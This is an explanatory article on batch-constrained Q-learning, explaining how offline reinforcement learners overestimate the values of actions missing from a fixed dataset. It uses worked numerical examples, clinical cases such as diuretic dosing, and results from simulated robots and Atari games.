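# Batch-constrained Q-learning: how keeping to recorded actions limits extrapolation error, and what that does for safety

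## Learning to act from a fixed record of past decisions

Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) is an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed dataset of past decisions without trying actions itself. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced it in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019, first released in December 2018) after finding that the standard algorithms of the time failed on such datasets. They traced the failure to extrapolation error, which occurs when a learner wrongly estimates the value of actions missing from its data. BCQ limits this error by restricting the learner to actions similar to those in the dataset.

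Reinforcement learning studies how to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. The program usually learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting. This is impractical in many fields where people would like to use it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, name robotics, teaching and health care as fields where trials are too expensive, and driving and health care as fields where trials can hurt someone. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* warns that a program experimenting with insulin doses to get good short-term glucose readings may prescribe enough to put the patient in hospital. But hospitals already hold years of records of past decisions and their results, and offline (or batch) reinforcement learning tries to learn a good policy from such records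 alone.

### A hospital's diuretic decisions

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, applied the idea to a routine decision on hospital wards. Loop diuretics make the kidneys pass more salt and water, which helps patients with fluid in their lungs, but physicians differ a good deal over when to start and stop them. The researchers tried to learn a daily rule for giving the drug that would keep more patients alive. They used the records of 36,570 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2015 and 2019, all of adults who came in through the emergency department and needed oxygen within a day.

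A *state* describes the situation at the moment of decision. Here, each patient's state on each day was first recorded as 243 numbers, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier drugs. Lee and colleagues then grouped these patient-days into 60 types. An *action* is what the decision-maker does, here giving or withholding a loop diuretic that day. A *reward* is a number that scores the result. Lee and colleagues set it to 0 on every day but the last, when it was 100 if the patient left hospital alive and −100 if the patient died. They stopped counting after eight days. Each day of a stay yields one *transition*, made up of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The *batch* is the collection of all transitions. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

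The quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Lee and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a reward of 100 for a discharge six days ahead counts for 100 × 0.99⁶, or about 94. With γ = 0.5 it would count for less than 2, and whether a patient lived or died at the end of the week would barely affect the learner's choices.

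The underlying mathematical model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Hospital records only approximate this. A physician may withhold a diuretic because the patient looks frail in a way that no laboratory value shows, and the records will then make withholding look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues chose their 243 features with a clinician to limit such confounding, but acknowledge that some may remain.

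### Q-values and the Q-learning update

The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy thereafter. Anyone who had the right Q-values for the best possible policy could act well without further planning, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, starts from arbitrary Q-values and corrects them one transition at a time. For each transition it computes a target,

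r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that target:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

As an invented example, suppose the physician gave the diuretic on the third day of a stay, and the current Q-value for doing so is 80. The stay continued, so the reward was 0. For the patient's state the next morning, the current Q-values are 90 for giving the drug again and 84 for withholding it. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves from 80 to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 89.1 = 80.91. On the last day of a stay there is no next state, so the target is just the reward, 100 or −100.

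The reward is 0, so the whole 89.1 comes from the learner's own estimate for the following day. Training one Q-value towards a target that contains another is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the learner use each day of each stay without waiting for the outcome, and over repeated passes the effect of a death or a discharge spreads from the last day's Q-values back to the first day's. Errors spread back in the same way. If the estimate of 90 is too high, the third day's target will be too high as well, and the second day's target will include part of the excess.

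The update also ignores what the physician did the next morning. She may well have withheld the drug, but the target still uses the 90, because Q-learning estimates what would follow if somebody took the best action from then on. Algorithms with this property are *off-policy*, meaning they can learn about one policy from decisions that another policy made. The policy that made the recorded decisions is the *behaviour policy*. It can be a person, a program or a mixture of earlier policies, and in the Michigan data it is the physicians taken together. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) explain in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that this can work because the consequences of a given action in a given state depend only on the environment, not on who chose the action.

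### DQN and DDPG

With 60 states and two actions, the Q-values fit in a table of 120 numbers. (Lee and colleagues computed theirs from estimated transition probabilities instead of single updates, applying BCQ's restriction throughout.) A table doesn't work for camera images or a robot's joint angles, where hardly any state occurs twice, so the Q-values have to come from a function that generalises across similar states, usually a neural network.

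In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such a network on Atari video games and called it a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and its output was one Q-value for each of the 4 to 18 available actions. With the same architecture and settings for every game, it beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

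Q-learning tends to become unstable when a neural network estimates the Q-values, and the mature form of DQN uses two methods to counter this. The first is the *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions (the latest million frames, for Mnih and colleagues) from which training draws small random samples. The buffer allows each transition to be used in many updates, and random sampling breaks up long runs of nearly identical frames. Random sampling also weakens a feedback loop in which the currently favoured action determines the next data, which then determines the next favoured action.

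The second device is the *target network*, an older copy of the network that computes the targets and that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally. Without it, every change to the network would also shift the targets, because they contain Q-values. Lillicrap and colleagues instead move the copy slightly toward the current network at each step, setting θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, where θ is the network's weights, θ′ is the copy's weights, and τ is far below 1. In many of their test tasks, learning went very badly without a target network.

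DQN finds the best action by comparing the Q-values of all possible actions, which is easy when there are eighteen. It can't compare every action when the action is an insulin rate that can take any value in a range, or a set of forces on a robot's joints. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions, and that fine control needs far more settings. Searching the continuous range for the highest Q-value at every step takes too long.

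Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), gives that search to a second network. This network, the *actor*, maps a state to an action, μ(s), and the Q-network becomes the *critic*. The critic learns from the target r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)), which replaces the maximum with the actor's choice. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's value for the action the actor outputs. With the same settings throughout, DDPG solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks. On the harder ones, the critic's values matched the real returns less well, though the policies were often still good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) lists overestimated values and sensitivity to settings as DDPG's known weaknesses. DQN for discrete actions and DDPG for continuous ones were standard choices in the later 2010s, and Fujimoto and colleagues single out these two algorithms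 as unfit for a fixed batch.

### With and without new trials

Although DQN and DDPG are off-policy algorithms, they normally keep collecting their own data while they train, which helps explain why they can have trouble with somebody else's. Mnih and colleagues had DQN act at random at first, then lowered the share of random actions to a tenth over the first million frames. The rest of the time, DQN took the action with the highest Q-value. All of this experience went into the replay buffer, so the buffer kept gaining new data about the actions that the current Q-values favoured.

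To go offline in the general recipe that Levine and colleagues set out, one loads the dataset into the buffer at the start and sets the number of new transitions per round to zero. The change is small, but the learner can no longer correct a wrong value by trying the action. Suppose that the 90 in the diuretic example is wrong and that giving the drug again really leads to an average return of 70. An online learner takes the action because its Q-value is high, and gets lower returns than it predicted. If each trial supplies a target of 70 and each update removes a tenth of the excess, the estimate stands near 72 after twenty trials. Fujimoto and colleagues note that some overestimation can even help online, because it leads the learner to explore unfamiliar states and actions. An offline learner can make the same error, but if the batch holds no case of the action in that state, the false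 value stays and bootstrapping spreads it to other estimates.

### Copying the record and improving on it

*Behaviour cloning* uses a batch without Q-values. It trains a model by supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state, and ignores the rewards. Because it doesn't estimate the value of actions, it cannot overestimate it. However, it copies poor decisions along with good ones, and its mistakes compound. Levine and colleagues present a bound for the favourable case in which every action in the training data is optimal. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε in states like those in the data, the best available guarantee on the expected number of mistakes over a task of H steps grows as H²ε. This is because a single mistake can lead to states the data never covered, where the policy may keep making mistakes until the end. If a teacher could label the states that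 the learner itself reaches, the growth would be only Hε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, H²ε is 100, which guarantees nothing, while Hε is 1.

Offline reinforcement learning aims to outperform the decisions it learns from, and sometimes it does. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, used a program in place of a competent clinician to dose insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Two offline algorithms trained on the program's decisions outperformed it in the simulator. But when Frost and colleagues averaged the same records into four-hour blocks, a common practice in the field, every policy did worse than the program. Evaluation on the averaged records overestimated the policies, predicting returns 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. This is a concern because most of the medical evidence is retrospective.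 Of 50 health-care studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 had evaluated their policies only on historical data, and three had run a prospective trial on people.

The diuretic study belongs with the 45. Lee and colleagues estimate from the 2019 records that their policy would have lowered mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a confidence interval that extends to no improvement. They obtained the figure by giving more weight to recorded stays in which the physicians made the same decisions as the policy would have, and they ask for prospective validation before anyone relies on it.

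A policy can improve on the record only by departing from it somewhere, and Levine and colleagues describe the resulting problem as one of answering "what if" questions. The diuretic policy departs very little. It leaves the decision to the clinicians in 36 of the 60 states, recommends what most of them did in another 22, and goes against the majority in only two. In those two states, physicians gave the drug about a third of the time, and the policy always gives it. The 2019 records alone contain about a thousand patient-days on which physicians gave the drug in those states, with known outcomes. If they had never given it there, the batch would have contained no outcomes from which to estimate its Q-value.

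## Extrapolation error: how actions missing from the data get false values

A learner that keeps its Q-values in a table never updates the entry for an action missing from the batch, so the entry keeps its starting value. Suppose the Michigan physicians had never given a diuretic in one of the 60 states. In a table that started at 0, giving the drug would look worse than withholding it, because most patients survive and the recorded action's value would be well above 0. In a table that started at 100, giving the drug would look as good as a certain and immediate discharge. A neural network has the same problem, but it is harder to see. The network computes a value for any state and action from weights fitted to other cases, and the output looks the same whether a thousand similar transitions support it or none.

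Fujimoto and colleagues define extrapolation error as the error in off-policy value estimates caused by a mismatch between the batch and the states and actions the current policy would visit. It enters an update when the learned policy picks an action a′ in the next state s′ and the batch contains few or no examples of that pair. Its size therefore depends on the policy as well as the batch. For example, records from physicians who rarely prescribe a drug can give a good estimate of how patients fare when the drug is rarely prescribed, but a very poor estimate of how they would fare if everyone got it.

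### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto and colleagues trace the error to three related factors, the most obvious of which is absent data. If the batch has no example of an action in a given state, the accuracy of the estimated value depends on how much similar data there is and how well the network generalises from it. An insulin rate halfway between two common rates will probably get a reasonable value, but a rate five times higher than any on record may get any value.

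Model bias arises when outcomes are partly random and the batch has too few of them. If an action always has the same outcome, a single case is enough. But suppose that a drug given on the last day leads to discharge nine times in ten and to death otherwise. With a reward of 100 for discharge and −100 for death, the drug's true value is 80. If the batch holds three cases, there is a chance of 0.9³, or about 73%, that all three patients survived, and the learner then estimates the value as 100. Because the drug is in the batch, a rule that permits only recorded actions doesn't remove this part of the error.

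Training mismatch can do harm even when the batch contains many examples of every action. Deep Q-learning samples uniformly from the batch, so common actions dominate the average error it minimises. An error of 10 on an action that makes up 1% of the batch adds 1 to the average squared error, about as much as an error of 1 on all the other actions. A network that can't fit every value will tend to fit those of the common actions and get the rare action's value wrong. This matters a great deal if the learned policy always takes the rare action.

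Giving more weight to the transitions that the learned policy favours doesn't correct extrapolation error if the favoured actions aren't in the batch, because there are no transitions to weight. Fujimoto and colleagues warn of this failure, and *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same objection.

### From a missing action to a wrong value for a recorded one

Absent data is what BCQ's restriction targets most directly. It does its damage in four steps.

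Training compares a Q-value with a target only for state-action pairs in the batch, so it never directly reduces the errors for other pairs, as Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. These errors can remain even when the Q-values fit the batch perfectly. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove this for the simpler task of estimating the value of a given policy. If the policy can get from a recorded pair to even one pair that the batch lacks, infinitely many wrong sets of Q-values satisfy the update equation exactly on all the data. In their smallest example, every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, and the batch holds one transition, from state s₀ to state s₁. Suppose the network gives the missing action in s₁ a value of 100 and the recorded action in s₀ a value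 of 99. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the training error is zero.

A network may underrate an unfamiliar action as easily as overrate it, but Q-learning builds its target from the highest estimate, which is more likely to belong to an overrated action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives a formula for a simple case. If m actions have the same true value, and each estimate is off by an independent random amount between −1 and 1, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. The errors average zero, yet the excess is a third with two actions and 0.89 with the 18 actions of some Atari games. DDPG does not compare a list of actions, but training pushes its actor towards actions the critic rates higher, including actions far from any data.

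Bootstrapping carries the error on to actions that are in the record, because the inflated value of a′ is part of the target for the recorded pair (s,a). Kumar and colleagues put a bound on the total:

ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′)]

Here ζₖ is the distance between the Q-value and the true value under the best policy after k rounds of updates, and δₖ is the new error made in fitting the latest targets. The maximum runs over next actions a′, and E averages over next states s′. With γ = 0.99, about 90% of an error can remain after it passes back ten steps. If each round adds an error of at most δ, the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ. *SMAC* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which overestimates of unrecorded actions raise the targets, which can reinforce the policy's choice of those same actions.

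Finally, no new data arrives to correct the false value, as Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) note in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A larger batch from the same source may not help either. If a physician never gives a drug to patients in a particular state, even a million patient-days of that physician's records will contain no examples of it being given in that state.

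Underestimating an action's value does less harm than overestimating it. The action is not chosen when the learner takes the maximum, so its value does not enter any target. The learner only misses the chance to find out that the action was good.

### A worked example with one state

Take an environment with a single state. The batch contains one action there, a, which pays a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.99, the true value of taking it for ever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A second action, b, is available but doesn't occur in the batch. The target for the recorded action is

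1 + 0.99 × max(Q(a), Q(b)).

Suppose first that the network's estimate for b is always 5 lower than its estimate for a. The maximum is then Q(a), and training settles at the correct value of 100.

Now suppose that the network always rates b 5 above a. If Q(a) starts at the correct 100, the first target is 1 + 0.99 × 105 = 104.95. Moving Q(a) up to that level also moves Q(b) up, to 109.95, because the network keeps the gap between them. The next target is therefore higher again, at about 109.85. The climb ends only where the estimate equals its own target:

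Q(a) = 1 + 0.99 × (Q(a) + 5), which gives Q(a) = 595.

The network's estimate for the recorded action is now almost six times the true value, even though the training error is zero. A gap of 5 on an action missing from the data has caused an error of 495 in that estimate.

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) offers a way to interpret this result. If the errors stay the same from one policy to the next, they act like an extra reward, and the estimated value is the true value plus the discounted sum of the errors along the policy's path. Here each step appears to give a reward of 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so the estimated value is 5.95/0.01 = 595. Maximising the estimate therefore means maximising the discounted sum of rewards and errors together.

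A network's error may also grow in proportion to the values themselves, and small percentages then have large effects:

| Rating of the unrecorded action, relative to the recorded one | Where the recorded action's value settles |
|---|---|
| 5 below | 100, which is correct |
| 1 above | 199 |
| 5 above | 595 |
| 1% above | 10,000 |
| 2% above | nowhere: it grows without limit |

With a 1% overestimate, each update multiplies the old value by 0.99 × 1.01 = 0.9999 before adding the reward, so the discount is just enough to keep the value from growing without limit. With a 2% overestimate, the factor is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, which exceeds 1, so the value keeps growing. Starting from 100, it passes 3 million after a thousand full updates.

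These calculations don't use the true value of b. Taking b could give a reward of 2 per step or wreck the machine, and every number in the table would be the same.

The fixed gaps are a simplification, since the gap in a real network changes during training. But *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same runaway growth in neural networks and calls it self-excitation. The recorded action and the policy's preferred next action share the network's weights, so an update that raises the recorded action's value also raises the next action's value. If the next action's value rises by more than 1/γ times as much, the target moves away faster than the estimate can approach it, and the gap is larger at the next update. With γ = 0.99, a ratio of just over 1.01 is enough. Yue and colleagues computed how far a change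 at one input spreads in a simple two-layer network, and found that the value at a distant input changed by about 4.5 times as much. They also found that when values diverge, the policy's actions tend to drift to the extremes of the permitted range, where such a network readily produces large values.

### The training target and the final choice

The false value of b can do harm at two points. During training, it enters the target for a. After training, the policy compares the Q-values and takes b because 600 is more than 595. Preventing one of these problems doesn't prevent the other.

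In an appendix to the original BCQ paper, Fujimoto and colleagues give an example where every recorded action has the correct value, but the method still chooses the wrong action. They use kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded cases of that action, giving more weight to those from similar states. Its training targets use only actions recorded in the next state, so false values can't enter through the targets.

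The environment has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ pays 1, and everything else pays 0. The best behaviour is to take a₁ in s₀, which leads to s₁, and then a₀ in s₁, which leads back. The batch consists of exactly these two transitions, so the values must satisfy

Q(s₀,a₁) = 1 + γQ(s₁,a₀) and Q(s₁,a₀) = γQ(s₀,a₁).

The solution is Q(s₀,a₁) = 1/(1 − γ²) and Q(s₁,a₀) = γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99 these come to 50.25 and 49.75, and both are correct.

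To act in s₁, the learner needs a value for a₁ there, but its only example of a₁ comes from s₀. An average over one example equals that example's value, however different the state, so a₁ also gets 50.25 in s₁. This is higher than the correct value of 49.75 for a₀, so the learner takes a₁, receives no reward, stays in s₁ and repeats the same choice forever. Its return from s₀ is 1, whereas the recorded behaviour would have earned 50.25.

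In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) report a similar separation in neural networks. They trained an active learner that played Atari games and a passive learner that used only the active one's data. In one test, both networks trained on the same transitions towards the active learner's targets. The passive learner no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it, and they attribute the failure mainly to networks extrapolating wrongly to actions that are rare in the data. This is good evidence that clean targets aren't sufficient to prevent the failure, at least for Atari games and learners of this kind.

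Restricting only the final choice to recorded actions isn't enough, because the training targets can still include false values for unrecorded ones. Suppose a state has two recorded actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The second gives 0 and leads to a state from which no reward can be reached, but where the network's estimate for some unrecorded action is 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the second action is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, which is higher than the first action's 1. A policy that takes only recorded actions will still choose the second, although its true value is 0.

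The one-step method in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* avoids the problem during training by estimating the value of the behaviour policy, whose next actions occur in the data. It then improves on that policy only once. This step could still choose an action with a falsely high value, so the method also keeps the improved policy close to the recorded actions. BCQ instead keeps updating its policy, and applies its restriction to both the training targets and the choice of action.

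### Maximisation bias, bootstrapping error and the deadly triad

Maximisation bias is the oldest of three related problems that overlap with extrapolation error. It is the upward bias that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) identifies it as the cause of Q-learning's systematic overestimation. It occurs even when every action is on record, because random outcomes and unfinished training make the estimates noisy. The usual treatment is double Q-learning, in which one set of Q-values selects the next action and another evaluates it, so an action that one set overrates by chance gets a separate estimate from the other.

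This separation helps much less against extrapolation error, because both sets of Q-values learn from the same batch and lack data on the same actions. In the one-state example, if both sets rate b 5 above a, one selects b, the other also values it at 5 more than a, and the recorded action's value still settles at 595. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive learners used a form of double Q-learning and still failed. In online learning, fresh data also limits how far a learner can exploit any one error. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* contrasts this with a fixed batch, where the same errors remain in every round and each round can exploit them further.

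Kumar and colleagues use *bootstrapping error* to mean the error that comes from computing training targets with actions outside the training distribution, and that accumulates through updates. This is largely the same failure as extrapolation error, but the term is narrower. It excludes model bias, which affects recorded actions too, and the kernel example, in which every target was right and only the final comparison was wrong.

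The deadly triad, named in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, is the combination of function approximation (such as a neural network), bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which can make Q-values grow without bound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) explains it with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). The example has two states, the first of which leads to the second, and all rewards are 0. A single weight w determines both values, w for the first state and 2w for the second, so the correct weight is 0. The first state's target is γ × 2w, so if training updates only that state, each update changes w in proportion to (2γ − 1)w. When γ is above one half, this moves w further from 0. With γ = 0.99 and w = 1, the first state's estimate is 1 and its target is 1.98.

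This example involves no choice between actions and no maximum, so overrating an action can't cause the divergence. The weight grows without bound because the second state keeps supplying targets while its own value gets no updates. An unrecorded action that the policy favours also supplies targets without getting updates, so extrapolation error can trigger this kind of divergence.

Learning can also succeed when the triad is present. DQN combines all three elements and learned to play Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran 336 variants of it on 57 games, all of them online, with rewards capped so that no true value could exceed 100. No run's values became infinite. With plain Q-learning and no target network, 61% of runs produced estimates above 100 at some point. Across the experiments, estimates often rose above a million and then typically came back down.

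Yue and colleagues treat offline divergence as a problem of the network's design. They add layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, which weakens the link between recorded inputs and distant ones. In their tests this stopped the runaway growth without tighter limits on the policy, and scores rose considerably when data were scarce. Layer normalisation can't supply outcomes that the batch lacks, though, and stable values may still be wrong, as in the one-state example, where training is stable at 595.

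## When out-of-distribution actions lead to harmful overestimation

In the one-state example, overrating the unrecorded action by 5 inflated the recorded action's value almost sixfold, while underrating the unrecorded action by 5 did no harm. Results also vary widely with neural networks, where standard algorithms have failed to learn from a million steps of expert behaviour but succeeded with five thousand steps of random behaviour. Much of the difference comes from which actions the batch contains, but the algorithm, the network and the length of training matter too.

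Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated robots and video games, where researchers can check a Q-value by running the policy. Fujimoto and colleagues sampled 100 state-action pairs from the data, ran the learner's current policy from each pair to the end of the episode, and compared the discounted returns with the Q-values. A hospital could make this check only by treating patients as the policy recommends. Researchers can also easily test in a simulator whether the learned policy does worse than the behaviour policy. Inflated values and poor policies often occur together, but some experiments show one without the other.

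### Expert data and other narrow batches

In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues ran three experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. In each experiment, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and supplied the data. A second, passive DDPG agent started from its own random weights and trained on that data, controlling the robot only during evaluation.

- In the *final buffer* experiment, the active agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions (a standard deviation of 0.5, for motor commands between −1 and 1). The passive agent then trained on all million transitions. The noise was there to make the data cover many states and actions.
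- In the *concurrent* experiment, the two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing buffer. The noise was lighter, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
- In the *imitation* experiment, the active agent had finished training and acted as an expert. The researchers trained 15 such agents and kept the best five, each of which supplied a million transitions.

The passive agent did much worse than the active one in all three experiments. In the concurrent experiment, the gap was large in every trial, and the passive agent's value estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. In the final buffer experiment, the passive agent's value estimates were highly unstable even though the data was varied. With expert data, its value estimates diverged quickly and it failed to learn.

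The concurrent result is the hardest to blame on poor data, because the active agent learned from the same transitions using the same algorithm. The difference was that only the active agent could try the actions it overrated.

The failure on expert data makes sense because an expert hopper rarely falls. Its records contain few of the motor commands that cause a fall, so the passive agent can overrate those commands without correction. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that BCQ's values on the same data became less stable when they let it move further from the recorded actions.

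Kumar and colleagues saw the same failure with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer algorithm than DDPG, on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The reward in HalfCheetah is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The learned policies had negative returns, so the robot barely moved forward or ran backwards, but the Q-values learned in training were large and positive.

Adding data did not fix this problem, though it usually helps with overfitting, which looks similar. *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019) compares runs with 10,000 and 100,000 expert samples, and neither succeeded. With 100,000 samples, the policy got worse as training went on, and the Q-values diverged. In another run, the Q-values settled, but at the wrong level. The final policies did substantially worse than the average of the data they had learned from. More samples from an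 expert mostly add examples of the actions the expert already takes.

Data from a mediocre policy can also be narrow. Kumar and colleagues collected a million transitions from a single partly trained policy and used them to train TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two Q-networks and uses the lower value in its targets. TD3 did far worse than their own method, BEAR, which keeps the learned policy to actions the behaviour policy might have taken. Using the lower value reduces overestimation, but it has the same weakness as double Q-learning when both networks lack data on an action.

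*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) describes how careful people produce narrow data. In its example, an operator decides at each of ten stages of wear whether to keep running a machine or replace it. A cautious operator replaces it early to avoid a breakdown, so the records hold few cases of a worn machine left running. More years of records from the same cautious operator don't fill the gap. The missing cases would show the risk of breakdown, and without them a network may well overrate the option of running the machine a little longer.

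### Random behaviour and other broad batches

A random policy performs badly at almost any task, but it can select any action. Fujimoto and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of purely random actions on each of two toy tasks, swinging a pendulum upright and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm. DDPG learned both tasks from this data, though BCQ did better on the arm and its value estimates were steadier on the pendulum.

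The number of possible actions in these tasks helps explain the result. If we divide each motor's range into ten settings, the pendulum, with one motor, has ten possible actions, and 5,000 random steps include each about 500 times. The arm has 100 possible actions and about 50 examples of each. HalfCheetah has six motors and a million possible actions, so even a million random steps would include each action only once on average, and in a single state.

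Random data can still work on larger robots, because a network generalises between similar actions. Kumar and colleagues trained TD3 on a million random transitions from each of several simulated robots, and it often did well. It failed when trained on a million transitions from a near-optimal policy on the same robots. Because the algorithm and the amount of data were the same, this strongly suggests that the composition of the batch caused the difference. Kumar and colleagues explain that a random policy makes all actions equally likely, so none is out-of-distribution.

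However, a batch that covers every action can still miss many states. A robot that moves at random seldom gets up to speed, so its records contain little about how to run. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a random policy usually visits too few states for learning anything but simple problems. Such a batch may protect a learner against false value estimates without containing enough to learn a good policy.

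Programs that deliberately explore can cover more states. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022) tested offline algorithms on data from programs that explored simulated environments without any reward for a particular task. Unmodified TD3 consistently beat three offline algorithms (TD3+BC, CRR and CQL) that penalise or avoid unfamiliar actions. Offline learning matched or beat online learning on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a robot arm, but remained well short of the best policy on a running task. For the robot arm, random data worked better than data from any of the exploration programs.

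The largest test with broad data is by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five DQN agents online on each of 60 Atari games and saved all 50 million transitions each agent experienced. Each agent's batch therefore ranges from a beginner's play to that of a fully trained DQN. A quarter of the time, the games repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, which made them less predictable. They then trained new agents on these batches alone, with five times as many updates as the online agents had received.

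They scored each game so that 0% is random play and 100% is the fully trained online DQN:

| Offline algorithm | Games won against the online DQN, out of 60 | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| REM | 49 | 123.8% |
| QR-DQN | 45 | 118.9% |
| Averaged Ensemble-DQN | 43 | 112.1% |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 41 | 111.9% |
| Ensemble-DQN | 39 | 111.0% |
| DQN, original settings | 17 | 83.4% |

QR-DQN estimates the spread of possible returns instead of only their average. REM (random ensemble mixture), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, keeps many Q-value estimates and trains a new random mixture of them at every update. Neither is constrained to stay close to the recorded actions, yet on most games both outperformed the best policy that had contributed to the data. Plain DQN fell short, but changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, raised its result from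 83.4% to 111.9%. Both versions used the same batch, so missing actions alone can't explain plain DQN's shortfall.

To see how much data this takes, Agarwal and colleagues trained QR-DQN and REM on random samples of whole games from the recorded data for five of the Atari titles. With a tenth of the data, about 5 million transitions, both algorithms roughly matched the online DQN on most of the five. With a hundredth, about half a million transitions, performance collapsed, and in some runs the training error diverged. Even that smaller dataset is large by medical standards. The Michigan diuretic study, for example, had 36,570 hospital stays.

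The quality of the recorded play mattered less. When Agarwal and colleagues kept only the first 20 million frames of each record, from the period when DQN still played poorly, QR-DQN and REM outperformed the best policy in that reduced record on most games. A learner can use a batch of varied mistakes to estimate which actions lead to low returns. Behaviour cloning did badly on the full record because it copied the mistakes along with everything else.

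The result has two limits. Agarwal and colleagues reported each agent's best evaluation during training, and they mention that performance began to fall after a certain number of updates. They had to test the agents in the game to know when to stop, which someone with only a fixed batch can't do. Varied data also seems essential, since they note that standard algorithms failed on the same kind of games when all the data came from one partly trained DQN policy.

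Agarwal and colleagues also used simulated robots in an experiment modelled on Fujimoto and colleagues' final buffer experiment. They had a DDPG agent collect a million transitions on each of three robots, then trained DDPG, TD3 and BCQ offline on that data. TD3 did about as well as BCQ and clearly beat both offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data. The original failure with a varied buffer was therefore partly due to weaknesses in DDPG. But TD3 isn't a general solution, since it failed on Kumar and colleagues' narrow batches of the same size.

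### The tandem experiments

These comparisons differ in more than one respect, so it is hard to identify a cause. Ostrovski and colleagues tried to isolate it by extending the concurrent experiment to 57 Atari games and then changing one factor at a time. In their design, called *tandem learning*, an active Double-DQN agent played each game for 200 million steps. A passive agent with different starting weights chose no actions and trained on the same samples in the same order.

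The passive agents generally did much worse than the active ones. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. On average across the games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than three quarters of the states in the data after 100 million steps. However, Ostrovski and colleagues observed strong and growing overestimation in only about 12 of the 57 games, and a passive agent could fail in the other games without it.

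Suppose the usual action in some state is worth 10 and the network values it correctly, but a rare action is worth 2 and the network values it at 10.5. The policy will take the rare action and get 2 instead of 10. Someone monitoring the average Q-value over the batch would not notice the error, because the rare action hardly appears there.

Ostrovski and colleagues ran three tests in which they replaced parts of the passive agent's targets with the active agent's. They replaced the Q-values in the first, the choice of next action in the second, and both in the third. In the third test, the passive agent therefore trained towards the active agent's targets, which removed the overestimation. Even so, each change narrowed the gap between the agents only slightly. Pong, one of the easiest games, was an exception. It has only three actions, and in many states the choice among them has no lasting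 consequence, so a wrong value does little damage.

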